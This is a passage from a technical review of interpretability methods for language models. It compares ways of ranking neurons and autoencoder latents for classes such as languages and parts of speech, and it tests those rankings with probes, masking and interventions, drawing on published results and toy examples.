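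This limits class imbalance but also narrows the question, because "the rest" for one profession is at most four other professions. A latent that separates a profession from those four might not separate it from a fifth. The accuracies also need a baseline, since a probe that always predicted "no" would be right 80% of the time if exactly 20% of the examples were positive.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, use 113 binary datasets. They explain that researchers mostly think of latents as on or off, which makes yes-or-no targets a natural fit. The datasets include separate tasks for Manhattan, Brooklyn and the Bronx, and for three emotions in tweets. They split a dataset on whether one sentence follows from another into three tasks: entailment, neutral and contradiction. They score probes by AUC, so the chance level is the same for all tasks.

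They also varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, a range that includes the imbalance one-versus-rest creates for rare classes. Adding probes on latents to a set of ordinary methods did not meaningfully improve results at any share. In the standard setting, a probe on latents had the best validation score in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these probes made the average test result slightly worse.

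Later benchmarks have kept this format. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that SAEBench has since added a test based on the 113 datasets. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses both collections, with 36 tasks in its version of the first, and averages accuracy over the tasks. The lack of an overall ranking does little harm here because the benchmarks aim to give each autoencoder a single score, not to order its latents. But the averages depend on how the datasets were split. In an average over the 113 tasks, the entailment dataset counts three times as much as a dataset with one yes-or-no question.

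SAEBench has one test that considers the classes together, Targeted Probe Perturbation. It trains a binary probe for each class, sets the latents most relevant to that class to zero, and measures how the accuracy of every class's probe changes. The score is high if removing a class's latents lowers the accuracy of that class's probe but not of the others. Karvonen and colleagues remove between 5 and 500 latents at a time and focus on the results for 20. In the toy example, n2 would score poorly as a noun neuron, because setting it to zero would also make determiners look like verbs on that neuron.

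## Languages as classes: selecting neurons by uneven firing

Languages are a convenient set of properties because each text is normally in one language and comes labeled with it, so nobody has to tag individual words. Two papers used such labels to look for neurons tied to particular languages in large language models. In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) scored neurons for one language at a time, using average precision. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave each neuron a single score based on all the languages together.

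Most of the neurons here come from inside a layer rather than from its output. Tang and colleagues use the values in each layer's feed-forward block just after the activation function, which gives about 352,000 neurons in the smallest version of Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters (7B). Kojima and colleagues count 1.36 million in the same model, so they must include other components too.

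### One language against the rest

Kojima and colleagues collected 500 texts in each of six languages: English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. To score a neuron for French, they averaged its activations over the tokens of each text, sorted all 3,000 texts by this average, and calculated the average precision with the French texts as positives and the other 2,500 as negatives. Doing this for each language gave six rankings of the neurons.

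They kept the top 1,000 and bottom 1,000 neurons from each ranking. The bottom of each ranking contains neurons whose activations are lowest in the target language, so including them solves the problem with determiners in the toy data.

Every language gets exactly 2,000 neurons under this rule, so the method can't show whether a model has more neurons for one language than for another.

### The entropy of firing rates

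Tang and colleagues start from how often a neuron fires, meaning how often its activation is above zero. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model and recorded the share of tokens on which each neuron fired. They then divided a neuron's rates by their sum, so that the scaled rates p₁, p₂, … add up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

H = −Σ p_k × ln p_k

This measure is called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. It is 0 for a neuron that fires in only one language and highest for a neuron that fires equally often in all of them. The maximum is the logarithm of the number of languages, which is 1.10 nats for three languages and 1.95 for seven.

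The table gives four examples with three languages. The last column shows the result when the analyst selects neurons with an entropy below 0.8 and assigns each to every language in which it fires on more than 51.5% of tokens.

| French | Spanish | Japanese | Entropy | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | French |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.09 | None |
| 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.64 | None |
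| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.79 | French and Spanish |

The third neuron hardly ever fires, but it has the same entropy as the first because scaling removes the overall firing rate. The method therefore needs a minimum rate to exclude it. Tang and colleagues set the minimum at the 95th percentile of all firing rates, which was 0.515 for the 70B version of Llama 2. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) describes the method as using this minimum twice, first to remove neurons that don't exceed it in any language and then, after the selection by entropy, to determine which languages each remaining neuron belongs to.

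*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes Zhang and colleagues' revised score, which subtracts λ times a neuron's highest firing rate from its entropy. This adds a preference for active neurons to the score. With λ = 1, the first neuron in the table scores −0.16 and the third scores 0.63.

### Why this is not a ranking for each language

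The entropy doesn't show which language a neuron favours. Rates of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both give 0.64, and only the threshold assigns the first neuron to French and the second to Spanish. The result is an unordered set of neurons for each language. Sorting the French set by entropy would put the most exclusive neurons first, but those neurons may not matter most for French.

A neuron can belong to several sets, as the fourth example does. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) states that a shared neuron still counts as specific to each of its languages if its entropy is low. A small difference in firing rate can also change the assignment. If the fourth neuron fired on 50% of Spanish tokens instead of 60%, its entropy would barely change, but it would count only as a French neuron.

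Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, about 23,000 in Llama 2 70B. The sets for the seven languages add up to 34,527, so the average selected neuron belongs to about 1.5 of them. English has 836 neurons, and each other language has between 4,980 and 6,154. Tang and colleagues suggest that English needs fewer because it dominates the training data.

Applying the method to the toy data reveals another limitation:

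| Neuron | Noun | Verb | Determiner | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.04 |
| n2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| n3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| n4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.04 |

Selecting the two neurons with the lowest entropy would keep n2 and n3 and drop n1 and n4, although only n1 and n4 respond to a single class. Their activations average zero for the other two classes, so random variation makes them fire on half of those tokens. If every activation of n1 were lower by 1, it would separate nouns just as well, but its entropy would fall to about 0.01. With a minimum rate of 0.515, the selection would also assign n2 to nouns and n3 to nouns and verbs, leaving determiners with no neurons.

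Zero is a less arbitrary cut-off in a feed-forward block, where the activation function suppresses negative inputs. But many recent models use the SiLU function, which lets small negative values through.

*Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen et al., 2025) points out that the score also depends on which languages are included. A neuron that fires equally often in French and Spanish and never in other languages has an entropy of 0.69. Without Spanish in the data, its entropy is 0 and it appears specific to French. One-versus-rest scores have the same weakness.

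Mondal and colleagues propose an alternative that scores neurons separately for each language, by how often a neuron's activation exceeds the 90th percentile of its own activations in that language. Taken literally, this formula gives every neuron a score of about 10%, so it can't rank them. A common threshold for all neurons would avoid this problem, and their description mentions the "overall activation distribution", so the code may differ from the formula. Their method selected largely different neurons from those selected by entropy.

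### Overlap between languages

Kojima and colleagues report that fewer than 5% of neurons overlap between any two languages. This is true of XGLM-564M, a small multilingual model, where French and Chinese overlap the most, sharing 93 of 2,000 neurons. Two random sets of 2,000 would share about 18. But for BLOOM-560M, another multilingual model, they list 168 shared neurons (8.4%) for French and Spanish in their appendix.

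Low overlap results partly from scoring one language against the rest. Suppose a neuron's activation is equally high for Chinese and Japanese texts and low for all others. About half of its top-ranked texts are Chinese and half are Japanese, so its average precision is about 0.5 for each language, well below that of a neuron that responds only to Chinese. Its entropy is only about 0.69 out of a maximum of 1.95, so the entropy method would probably select it and assign it to both languages. Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of their Chinese and Japanese neurons overlapped.

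The bottom of the list penalizes sharing much less than the top does. With six equally common languages, chance is 0.167. A neuron that is lowest for one language scores about 0.088, and one that is equally low for two scores about 0.095 for each. The overlap counts also combine the two ends of the list, so a neuron that is high for French and low for Chinese counts as shared. This may help explain why French overlaps more with Chinese than with Spanish in XGLM-564M.

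Similar languages don't always have the most neurons in common. In Kojima and colleagues' data, Chinese and Japanese had the largest overlap in Llama 2 7B but shared only 5 of 2,000 neurons in BLOOM-560M, whose training data officially included no Japanese. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) cites earlier work on BLOOM in which similar languages didn't necessarily share many neurons. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) mapped the overlaps of entropy-selected neurons for 32 languages in two newer models, Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse.

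Both 2024 papers found most of their neurons in the first and last layers. They suggest that the early layers convert each language into a shared representation and the late layers convert it back. The pattern isn't universal. In the 7.1B version of BLOOM, Tang and colleagues found a total of 10 neurons in the first ten of 30 layers and 1,837 in the last layer. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) looked directly for neurons that move representations between languages and found that some, but not all, were language-specific.

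### Switching neurons off and changing their values

To test whether the neurons affect a model's output, Kojima and colleagues fixed each language's 2,000 neurons at their median values for texts in that language. They then had the model write 100 texts without a prompt and counted how many were in the target language. The table gives the average percentage over the six languages.

| Model | No change | Top 1,000 | Bottom 1,000 | Both |
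|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM-564M | 9.3 | 80.3 | 38.5 | 88.3 |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 12.3 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 92.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.5 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.2 | 19.7 | 16.2 | 22.0 |

The bottom neurons matter. For Chinese in BLOOM-1.7B, changing only the top neurons lowered the share from 6% to 1%, while changing only the bottom ones raised it to 89%. The effect was weaker in Llama 2, perhaps partly because the number of neurons changed was fixed at 2,000, which is 0.9% of the neurons in XGLM-564M but only 0.09% in Llama 2 13B.

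A model can write in the intended language and still translate badly. When a prompt asked for a translation from English into "a target language" without naming it, changing the German neurons made XGLM-564M produce German 38% of the time, but its translation quality score (BLEU) stayed at zero. In Llama 2 7B, the same change raised the share of German from 0 to 66% and BLEU from 2.6 to 17.7. When the prompt named the language, changing another language's neurons usually did little. The exception was a request for Japanese, where changing the Chinese neurons made 96% of the answers Chinese.

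Tang and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero. In Llama 2 7B, this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, mainly in the language the neurons belonged to. They also had GPT-4 rate the answers of Llama 2 70B to open-ended questions on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
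| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

Removing the selected neurons does much more damage than removing random ones, but the selected neurons aren't strictly specific to one language. Removing the Spanish neurons lowers the French score by 1.62 points, almost as much as the 1.69 points from removing the French neurons.

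Raising the neurons to their average value for a language made the model more likely to answer in that language. For Indonesian questions, the share of answers in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%. Quality ratings improved slightly in five of the six languages and fell in Vietnamese.

*Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the entropy selection on Google's Gemma 3 12B and again found the largest increases in perplexity when the neurons and the text matched in language. It also tested neurons that an existing method had selected using texts labelled by culture. These overlapped heavily with the language neurons, and the paper suggests that most of them are probably language neurons. Texts from different cultures are often in different languages, so an uneven firing rate can't show whether a neuron responds to culture or language.

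### Comparing whole distributions

A firing rate depends only on whether each activation is above zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* instead compares the full distribution of a neuron's activations in each language. The overlap coefficient of two languages is the area under both of their distribution curves, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical curves. The method divides the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between the groups is as small as possible. If that overlap is below a threshold, the method assigns the neuron to the smaller group.

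In the toy data, this assigns n1 to nouns (overlap of about 0.001), n4 to verbs (about 0.07) and n3 to determiners (about 0.01). Neuron n2 could go to nouns or determiners, because verbs overlap equally with both.

The paper tests the method on Llama 3.1 8B and SmolLM3-3B with the seven languages of the original entropy study. For each language, it replaces the selected neurons' activations with their average in the other languages and measures the increase in loss (the negative log-likelihood per token). For Llama 3.1 on Wikipedia text, the increase per neuron in the target language was 4.9 times as large as for entropy-selected neurons. The two methods mostly selected different neurons. Only 989 of the 4,587 that entropy selected were also among the new method's 2,972 single-language neurons.

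The two methods differed most for English. Replacing the values of the 61 English neurons selected by entropy had no measurable effect, but replacing the values of those selected by the new method raised the loss by 1.47. Between 63% and 72% of the new method's English neurons have a negative average activation on English text. This is another possible reason why few English neurons were found in Llama 2. The model may have many, but with negative activations that a firing rate can't detect.

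Looking only for neurons that belong to one language would miss most of the neurons the new method found for Chinese, since 93.3% of them belonged to several languages. Replacing the method's Chinese-only neurons raised the loss by only 0.01, compared with 0.33 for neurons selected by entropy. But replacing the 232 neurons assigned jointly to Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 for Chinese and 0.92 for Japanese.

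The new method selects neurons by the distance between languages, and these replacements move each neuron by that same distance, which might favour the method. The paper controlled for this by moving random neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. Moving the random neurons raised the loss in the target language by 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons, so the size of the change can't explain the result.

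The entropy score also depends on where one measures the activation. In these models, the feed-forward block multiplies the gate, the value that Tang and colleagues use, by a second value. The gate is positive about 25% of the time and the rate varies between languages, but the product is positive about half the time in every language. Entropy is then close to its maximum for most neurons and can't separate them well. In Llama 3.1, switching from the gate to the product lowered the ratio of damage in the target language to damage elsewhere from 22.8 to 4.5 for neurons selected by entropy, and from 273.7 to 193.9 for those selected by the distribution method.

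### Effects on tasks and on transfer between languages

Higher perplexity doesn't always mean worse results on a task. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) set neurons in Llama 2 7B to zero and tested the model on multiple-choice questions in three languages. Each column below gives the accuracy in one language after they zeroed neurons selected for that language.

| Selection | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
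|---|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Entropy | 45.8% | 34.1% | 38.3% |
| Random | 42.5% | 31.7% | 36.0% |
| Relevance | 34.8% | 33.1% | 22.3% |

In all three languages, removing random neurons did more harm than removing those selected by entropy. Le and Li conclude that firing more often in a language doesn't make a neuron necessary for it. Their own method traces each prediction back through the network to estimate every neuron's contribution, or relevance. Removing the neurons it identifies did more harm for English and Vietnamese, but the effect was not very selective. Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered performance by 14.9 points in Vietnamese and 10.6 in English. Removing the Chinese neurons did less harm than random removal.

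The distribution paper's tests on Llama 3.1 gave a different result. Replacing entropy-selected neurons lowered accuracy in the target language by an average of 2.75 points on the reading test that Le and Li used for Vietnamese, and by 6.96 points on school mathematics. Accuracy in other languages fell by 0.07 and 0.88 points, respectively. The two studies used different models and changed the neurons differently, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Llama 2 7B's accuracy also had less room to fall, since guessing on the reading test gives 25%.

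Even if these neurons are necessary for a language, strengthening them may not improve the model's performance in that language. Mondal and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B. They trained each model on a task in English, then tested it in another language with that language's neurons set to fixed values, such as their average or 90th-percentile activation on Wikipedia text.

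The first task was XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Setting the entropy-selected neurons to their average values changed Llama 3.1's accuracy from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese, from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi and from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu. The largest gain in the main comparison, across both models and both ways of selecting neurons, was 0.6 points. On XQuAD, a question-answering test, a few settings raised scores by several points, but others lowered them sharply. In Llama 3.1, setting the Chinese neurons to their average reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 56% to 10%.

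Mondal and colleagues also say that setting neurons to zero doesn't greatly reduce task performance. This is roughly true of their XNLI results but not of their XQuAD results. On XQuAD, zeroing the entropy-selected neurons reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 56% to 33% for Chinese in Llama 3.1, and from 39% to 13% for Vietnamese in Mistral Nemo.

Training the neurons didn't help either. Mondal and colleagues fine-tuned the attention layers and only those feed-forward neurons selected for English, the target language or both. XNLI accuracy in Llama 3.1 stayed within half a point of the original, and replacing the selected neurons with random ones gave similar results. However, training the attention layers each time may already have provided most of the possible improvement. Mondal and colleagues attribute the failures to polysemantic neurons, arguing that the changes disrupt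 the neurons' other functions. That would fit the losses on XQuAD, but none of their experiments tests what else the neurons respond to.

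## Testing whether a ranking is right

Nobody knows which of BERT's neurons encode nouns, so analysts test a ranking indirectly, by removing neurons from a probe or from the language model and measuring how much performance drops. Tests on a probe need only activations and labels, and they can reveal a bad ranking. Changing neurons inside the running model takes more work, but only this kind of test can show whether the model uses them.

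### Keeping only the top or bottom neurons

Dalvi and colleagues ran the simplest test in two ways. For masking, they kept the top or bottom neurons of the overall ranking, set all other activations in the test data to zero, and ran the trained probe again. For retraining, they trained a new probe on only the kept neurons. The table shows the accuracy for English part-of-speech tags in a translation model with about 2,000 neurons. The probe reaches 93.5% with all of them.

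| Neurons kept | Masking: top | Masking: bottom | Retraining: top | Retraining: bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.8% | 15.8% | 89.1% | 80.6% |
| 15% | 78.3% | 17.9% | 90.5% | 84.8% |
| 20% | 84.1% | 21.5% | 91.2% | 87.2% |

The top neurons do better in both versions, but at 10% the difference is 54 points with masking and only 8.5 with retraining.

Masking measures how much the trained probe relies on the kept neurons. A ranking by weight puts the neurons with the smallest weights last, so a probe left with only those neurons can hardly do anything. The 15.8% is close to the score from giving every word the same tag. Because the bottom neurons would score low almost automatically, their low score is weak evidence that they lack information.

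Masking can also make good neurons look bad, because the remaining weights and biases were chosen for a probe that uses all the neurons. Suppose a probe has the ideal weights for the four toy neurons, and an analyst keeps n2 and sets the rest to zero. The bias for nouns is about −34, which normally balances the large positive contributions that nouns get from n1, n2 and n3. Without n1 and n3, a token needs a value above 1.76 on n2 to be classified as a noun, but the average noun has 1.2. The masked probe correctly classifies 3% of nouns, 63% of verbs and nearly all determiners, for an overall accuracy of 55%. A new probe trained on n2 alone reaches 97% accuracy.

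Part of the problem is that zero is not a neutral value. The same masked probe reaches 89% if the analyst instead sets the missing neurons to their averages over all tokens.

Retraining avoids this problem and tests whether the kept neurons contain the information at all. By this test, even the bottom 200 neurons of the translation model contain a lot of it. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across the network, but unevenly. The two tests' results differed even more for German morphology. With the top 10% of the translation model's neurons, accuracy was 21.8% after masking and 79.3% after retraining.

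The difference between top and bottom neurons also varied between models. Averaged over four tagging tasks, after retraining, the top 10% beat the bottom 10% by 12.8 points in the translation models and 25.5 points in the language models. Dalvi and colleagues speculate that translation models spread information more widely, but add that the architecture might explain the difference. Their translation models process a sentence in both directions and their language models in only one. With layers of the same size, the language models would have half as many neurons, so 10% would be 100 neurons instead of 200, and a smaller set is less likely to contain enough information by accident.

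Comparing the top-ranked neurons with the bottom-ranked ones shows only that a ranking isn't backwards. Comparing the top-ranked neurons with randomly chosen ones is a better test, and it works best with small sets, because the difference shrinks as the sets grow.

### Separating the probe from the ranking

High accuracy after retraining could be due to a good ranking or a good probe. Antverg and Belinkov separated the two by using each probe with the other methods' rankings. They used a linear and a Gaussian probe and seven rankings: one each from the linear probe, the Gaussian probe and Probeless, the reverse of each, and a random one. For 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer in multilingual BERT, they trained both probes on the first k neurons of every ranking, for k up to 150.

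The results fell into three patterns:

- **Standard.** In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random one and the random one beat every reversed ranking.
- **Gaussian ahead.** Beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe was with its own. Most of the part-of-speech combinations were in this group.
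- **Linear ahead.** The Gaussian probe failed early, and the linear probe with a random or reversed ranking beat the Gaussian probe with its own. The Gaussian probe's accuracy sometimes fell as it got more neurons, in some cases below that of always guessing the most common value.

In the last two patterns, one method's worst neurons give higher accuracy than another method's best ones. This is probably because one of the probes is better suited to the data, so accuracy is not a reliable score for the ranking.

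The Gaussian probe's advantage seems to come partly from memorizing words. One way to check is to train the same probe on random labels, with one label assigned to each word type, so that every "the" might get label 2 and every "cat" label 1. Because these labels follow no linguistic pattern, the probe can predict them only by recognizing the words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones has a selectivity of 10 points. Another that scores 92% and 60% has a selectivity of 32 points, so its accuracy, though slightly lower, is better evidence that the neurons encode the attribute.

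In all 156 combinations, the linear probe was more selective than the Gaussian probe beyond a certain number of neurons, whichever ranking the probes used. This fits their sizes, since a larger probe can memorize more. For 50 neurons, the Gaussian probe estimates 1,325 numbers per class and the linear probe 51, counting its bias. Memorizing helps especially with parts of speech, because a function word such as "the" nearly always has the same tag. Antverg and Belinkov had already dropped labels with fewer than 100 different words, which mostly removes function words, so memorizing is probably a bigger problem on a full tag set.

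The same caution applies to the retraining results from Dalvi and colleagues. Their probe for English parts of speech reached 91.2% when retrained on the top 20% of neurons, slightly below the 91.6% from giving each known word its most frequent tag.

Low selectivity is a reason to distrust a probe's accuracy, but it doesn't show that the ranking is wrong. Rankings have to be compared using the same probe. When Antverg and Belinkov did this, the linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own for small sets of neurons, and more accurate with its own for large sets. The Probeless ranking did reasonably well but usually did worse than the other two. The best method therefore depends on how many neurons the analyst wants. All three pass the minimum test, since both probes did significantly better with the rankings in their proper order than with a random ranking, and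 significantly better with a random ranking than with the reversed ones.

### Comparing methods with each other

Fan and colleagues measured how much a ranking improves on a random choice. For each part-of-speech tag, they selected neurons in BERT and trained a linear classifier on them without penalties. The table shows the average accuracy over all tags and layers for different numbers of neurons.

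| Ranking | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Lasso | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Probeless | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| IoU | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Random | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Each task was to distinguish words with one tag from an equal number of other words, so guessing would score 0.50. A random set of 100 neurons scores 0.92, and the best ranking scores only 0.06 higher. With 30 neurons, the gap is 0.14. The test may also favour the lasso and ridge rankings, because the classifier used for scoring is nearly the same as the ones that produced them.

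For these reasons, Fan and colleagues proposed scoring methods by how much they agree with each other. Their first measure, AvgOverlap, is the average overlap between a method's top neurons and those of each other method, as a share of their union. NeuronVote also depends on the order of the neurons. It gives each neuron points for its place in every method's list, ranks the neurons by their points in a combined list, and scores each method by its overlap with that list. The scores below are averages over the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons in layers 1, 6 and 12 of BERT.

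| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Every method agrees with the others far more than a random list does, so none of them chooses neurons arbitrarily. Probeless and elastic net had the highest agreement of any two methods, sharing 66% of the neurons in each list in one comparison, or 49% of the two lists' union.

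Agreement is still weak evidence that a ranking is correct. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that several methods with nearly identical lists could outvote the rest, and that a method would score low if it found different but valid neurons. Both problems seem to affect these results. Three of the six methods are linear probes that differ only in their penalties. The Gaussian probe has the lowest agreement, although its ranking was the best for small sets in Antverg and Belinkov's experiment. It selects neurons greedily and skips redundant ones, so its list would differ from the others even if every neuron on it were informative.

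Probeless and lasso are also less independent than they look. When all the weights are zero, the loss gradient for each weight is proportional to the difference between that neuron's averages inside and outside the class, as under a very strong ridge penalty. An L1 penalty keeps a weight at zero unless the gradient's absolute value exceeds λ₁. So as one slowly lowers a very strong penalty, the first neuron to get a nonzero weight is the one with the largest absolute mean difference, which is also at the top of the Probeless list if Probeless uses absolute values.

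Fan and colleagues set both penalties to 0.01. In the search by Dalvi and colleagues, an L1 penalty of that size roughly halved accuracy, while an equal L2 penalty lowered it by less than three points. The data and models were different, but this suggests that 0.01 was strong for lasso and elastic net and mild for ridge. That would explain why lasso and elastic net agree with Probeless and ridge doesn't. Part of the 66% would then be due to the choice of penalty.

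The agreement also depends on the layer. Elastic net's NeuronVote score in BERT fell from 0.544 in layer 6 to 0.391 in layer 12, while Probeless fell only from 0.550 to 0.515. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that Probeless is more reliable in the last layer, where neurons are more correlated. It could equally mean that the linear probes select among near-duplicate neurons there, so several different lists would be just as good.

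All of these comparisons used balanced yes-or-no tasks, so they don't test multi-class rankings. A neuron that separates verbs from most other words can score well on these tasks without separating verbs from, say, participles. The comparisons also don't include an overall ranking. To test one, an analyst has to train a probe on the full set of tags using the top neurons and compare it with a probe trained on random neurons.

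### Changing neurons inside the model

All the tests so far measure whether a probe can extract information, but a model may carry information that it never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of "leftover" information from earlier processing. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarizes a 2021 test of this by Elazar and colleagues, who removed a property from a model's representations and measured the change in its behaviour. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions. A probe's accuracy in predicting a property did not correlate with the property's importance for the model's task.

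How well a probe can extract information and how much that information affects the model's output can differ in either direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. In the last layer, probes could extract the count from those parts, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

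Antverg and Belinkov tried two kinds of intervention on individual neurons. The first, setting the top-ranked neurons to zero, did very little. In most combinations, they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the model's output. When they zeroed 600 to 700, the model mostly produced meaningless punctuation. In some cases, zeroing the neurons at the bottom of a ranking gave better results than zeroing those at the top. Later layers may compensate for some of the damage. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) reports such a recovery after changes to early layers.

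They then moved the neurons toward the values of another class. To change a word from class z to class z′, they replaced each selected activation h with

h′ = h + α (q(z′) − q(z))

where q(z) is the neuron's average for class z, as in Probeless. The factor α is 8 for the top-ranked neuron and falls to 0 for the lowest-ranked one.

A successful intervention changes only the attribute. If the target is tense, "makes" should become "made", not "make" or "prepared". Antverg and Belinkov counted the share of words that kept their dictionary form but changed their value for the attribute. They increased the number of neurons until this share stopped rising. The table shows the share for layer 12 of multilingual BERT, with the number of neurons in brackets.

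| Attribute | Linear probe | Gaussian probe | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| English number | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| French number | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |
| French gender | 14% (170) | 6% (140) | 20% (60) |

Across all eight attributes and three layers, Probeless had the highest share in 19 of 24 cases and the linear probe in the other five. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, Probeless had the highest share in 11 cases and the linear probe in 8, and the two tied in 5. The Gaussian probe, which had the best ranking for small sets in the probing tests, was usually last. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a probe finds overlaps with the information the model uses but is not identical to it.

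The general conclusion is convincing, but the test favours Probeless. For an attribute with two values, a neuron's Probeless score is the distance between its average activations for those values, and the intervention moves each neuron by a multiple of that distance. The intervention therefore moves the top Probeless neurons furthest. The linear probe usually shares more neurons with Probeless than the Gaussian probe does, so the test may favour it too. A fairer comparison would move each method's neurons by the same total distance.

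The changes are also very large. In the toy data, turning a noun into a verb with n1 as the top neuron would mean moving n1 from 2.0 to 2.0 + 8 × (0 − 2.0) = −14, although no class averages less than 0 on n1. A model's reaction to such a value may not show how it uses the neuron in ordinary text.

Interventions can also make unwanted changes. In layer 2, moving 50 Probeless neurons for Spanish gender changed 49% of the words, but only 37% in the intended way. Zeroing the same neurons changed 1%, and none as intended. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) gives an intervention one score from 0 to 1 for how completely it changes the target property and another for how well it preserves the others, then takes the harmonic mean. (The paper calls the second score selectivity, which is unrelated to the selectivity of probes.) An intervention with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 gets 0.64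 overall. One that does nothing gets 0 overall because it preserves everything but changes nothing.

Setting neurons to zero can miss neurons that matter. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) studied four image-recognition networks. They divided each layer's units into 16 equal groups, based on how active the units were overall and how much higher or lower their average activation was for one class of image. Probes did well both with units that were much more active for the class and with units that were much less active for it. But setting units to zero hurt recognition most when they were more active for the class and also highly active overall. Setting the units that were less active for the class to zero had no effect.

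This may partly result from the method. If a unit is already near zero on images of junco birds, setting it to zero changes almost nothing for those images. In the toy data, verbs average zero on n2, so zeroing n2 would leave verbs at their usual value while moving nouns and determiners to the verb average. n2 would then seem not to matter for verbs, although it identifies them about as well as n4 does. Replacing a neuron's value with its average for a different class would avoid this problem.

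### Tests on larger models

More recently, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues tested neurons for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters (*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, 2025). For each phenomenon, they had 1,000 pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. They used half the pairs to find the 1% of neurons, across all layers' outputs, whose activation size differed most between the two kinds of sentence. They then set those neurons to zero and checked on the other half whether the model still gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

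Removing the neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 7.61 points, compared with 1.68 points for random neurons. Ranking and testing used separate sentences, which makes this result stronger than one from the same data. Replacing the neurons with their average values also did more harm than random removal. But the drop in accuracy varied greatly between models. It was 20.91 points in Gemma 3 4B, 12.72 in Mistral 7B, between 3.9 and 5.6 in four others, and 0.76 in DeepSeek 7B, which is less than the average for random neurons.

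The method may reliably select neurons that the model doesn't need. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relationship between how consistently the method selected the same neurons for a phenomenon in both halves of the data and how much harm removing those neurons did.

Random neurons are a fairly easy control to beat. A few neurons in a layer's output can have much larger activations than the rest, and removing one of those could damage many abilities at once. A more convincing test would compare the selected neurons with others that have similar activations, and check whether removing the neurons for one phenomenon harms performance on other phenomena less than on that one.

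To control a model, one can select neurons by their effect on its output instead of ranking them by how well they predict a label. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) does this and reports that changing 4 to 32 neurons, spread over the layers, is enough to steer a model on several tasks. These neurons are not necessarily the ones that carry the most information about a class.

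### Checking each class

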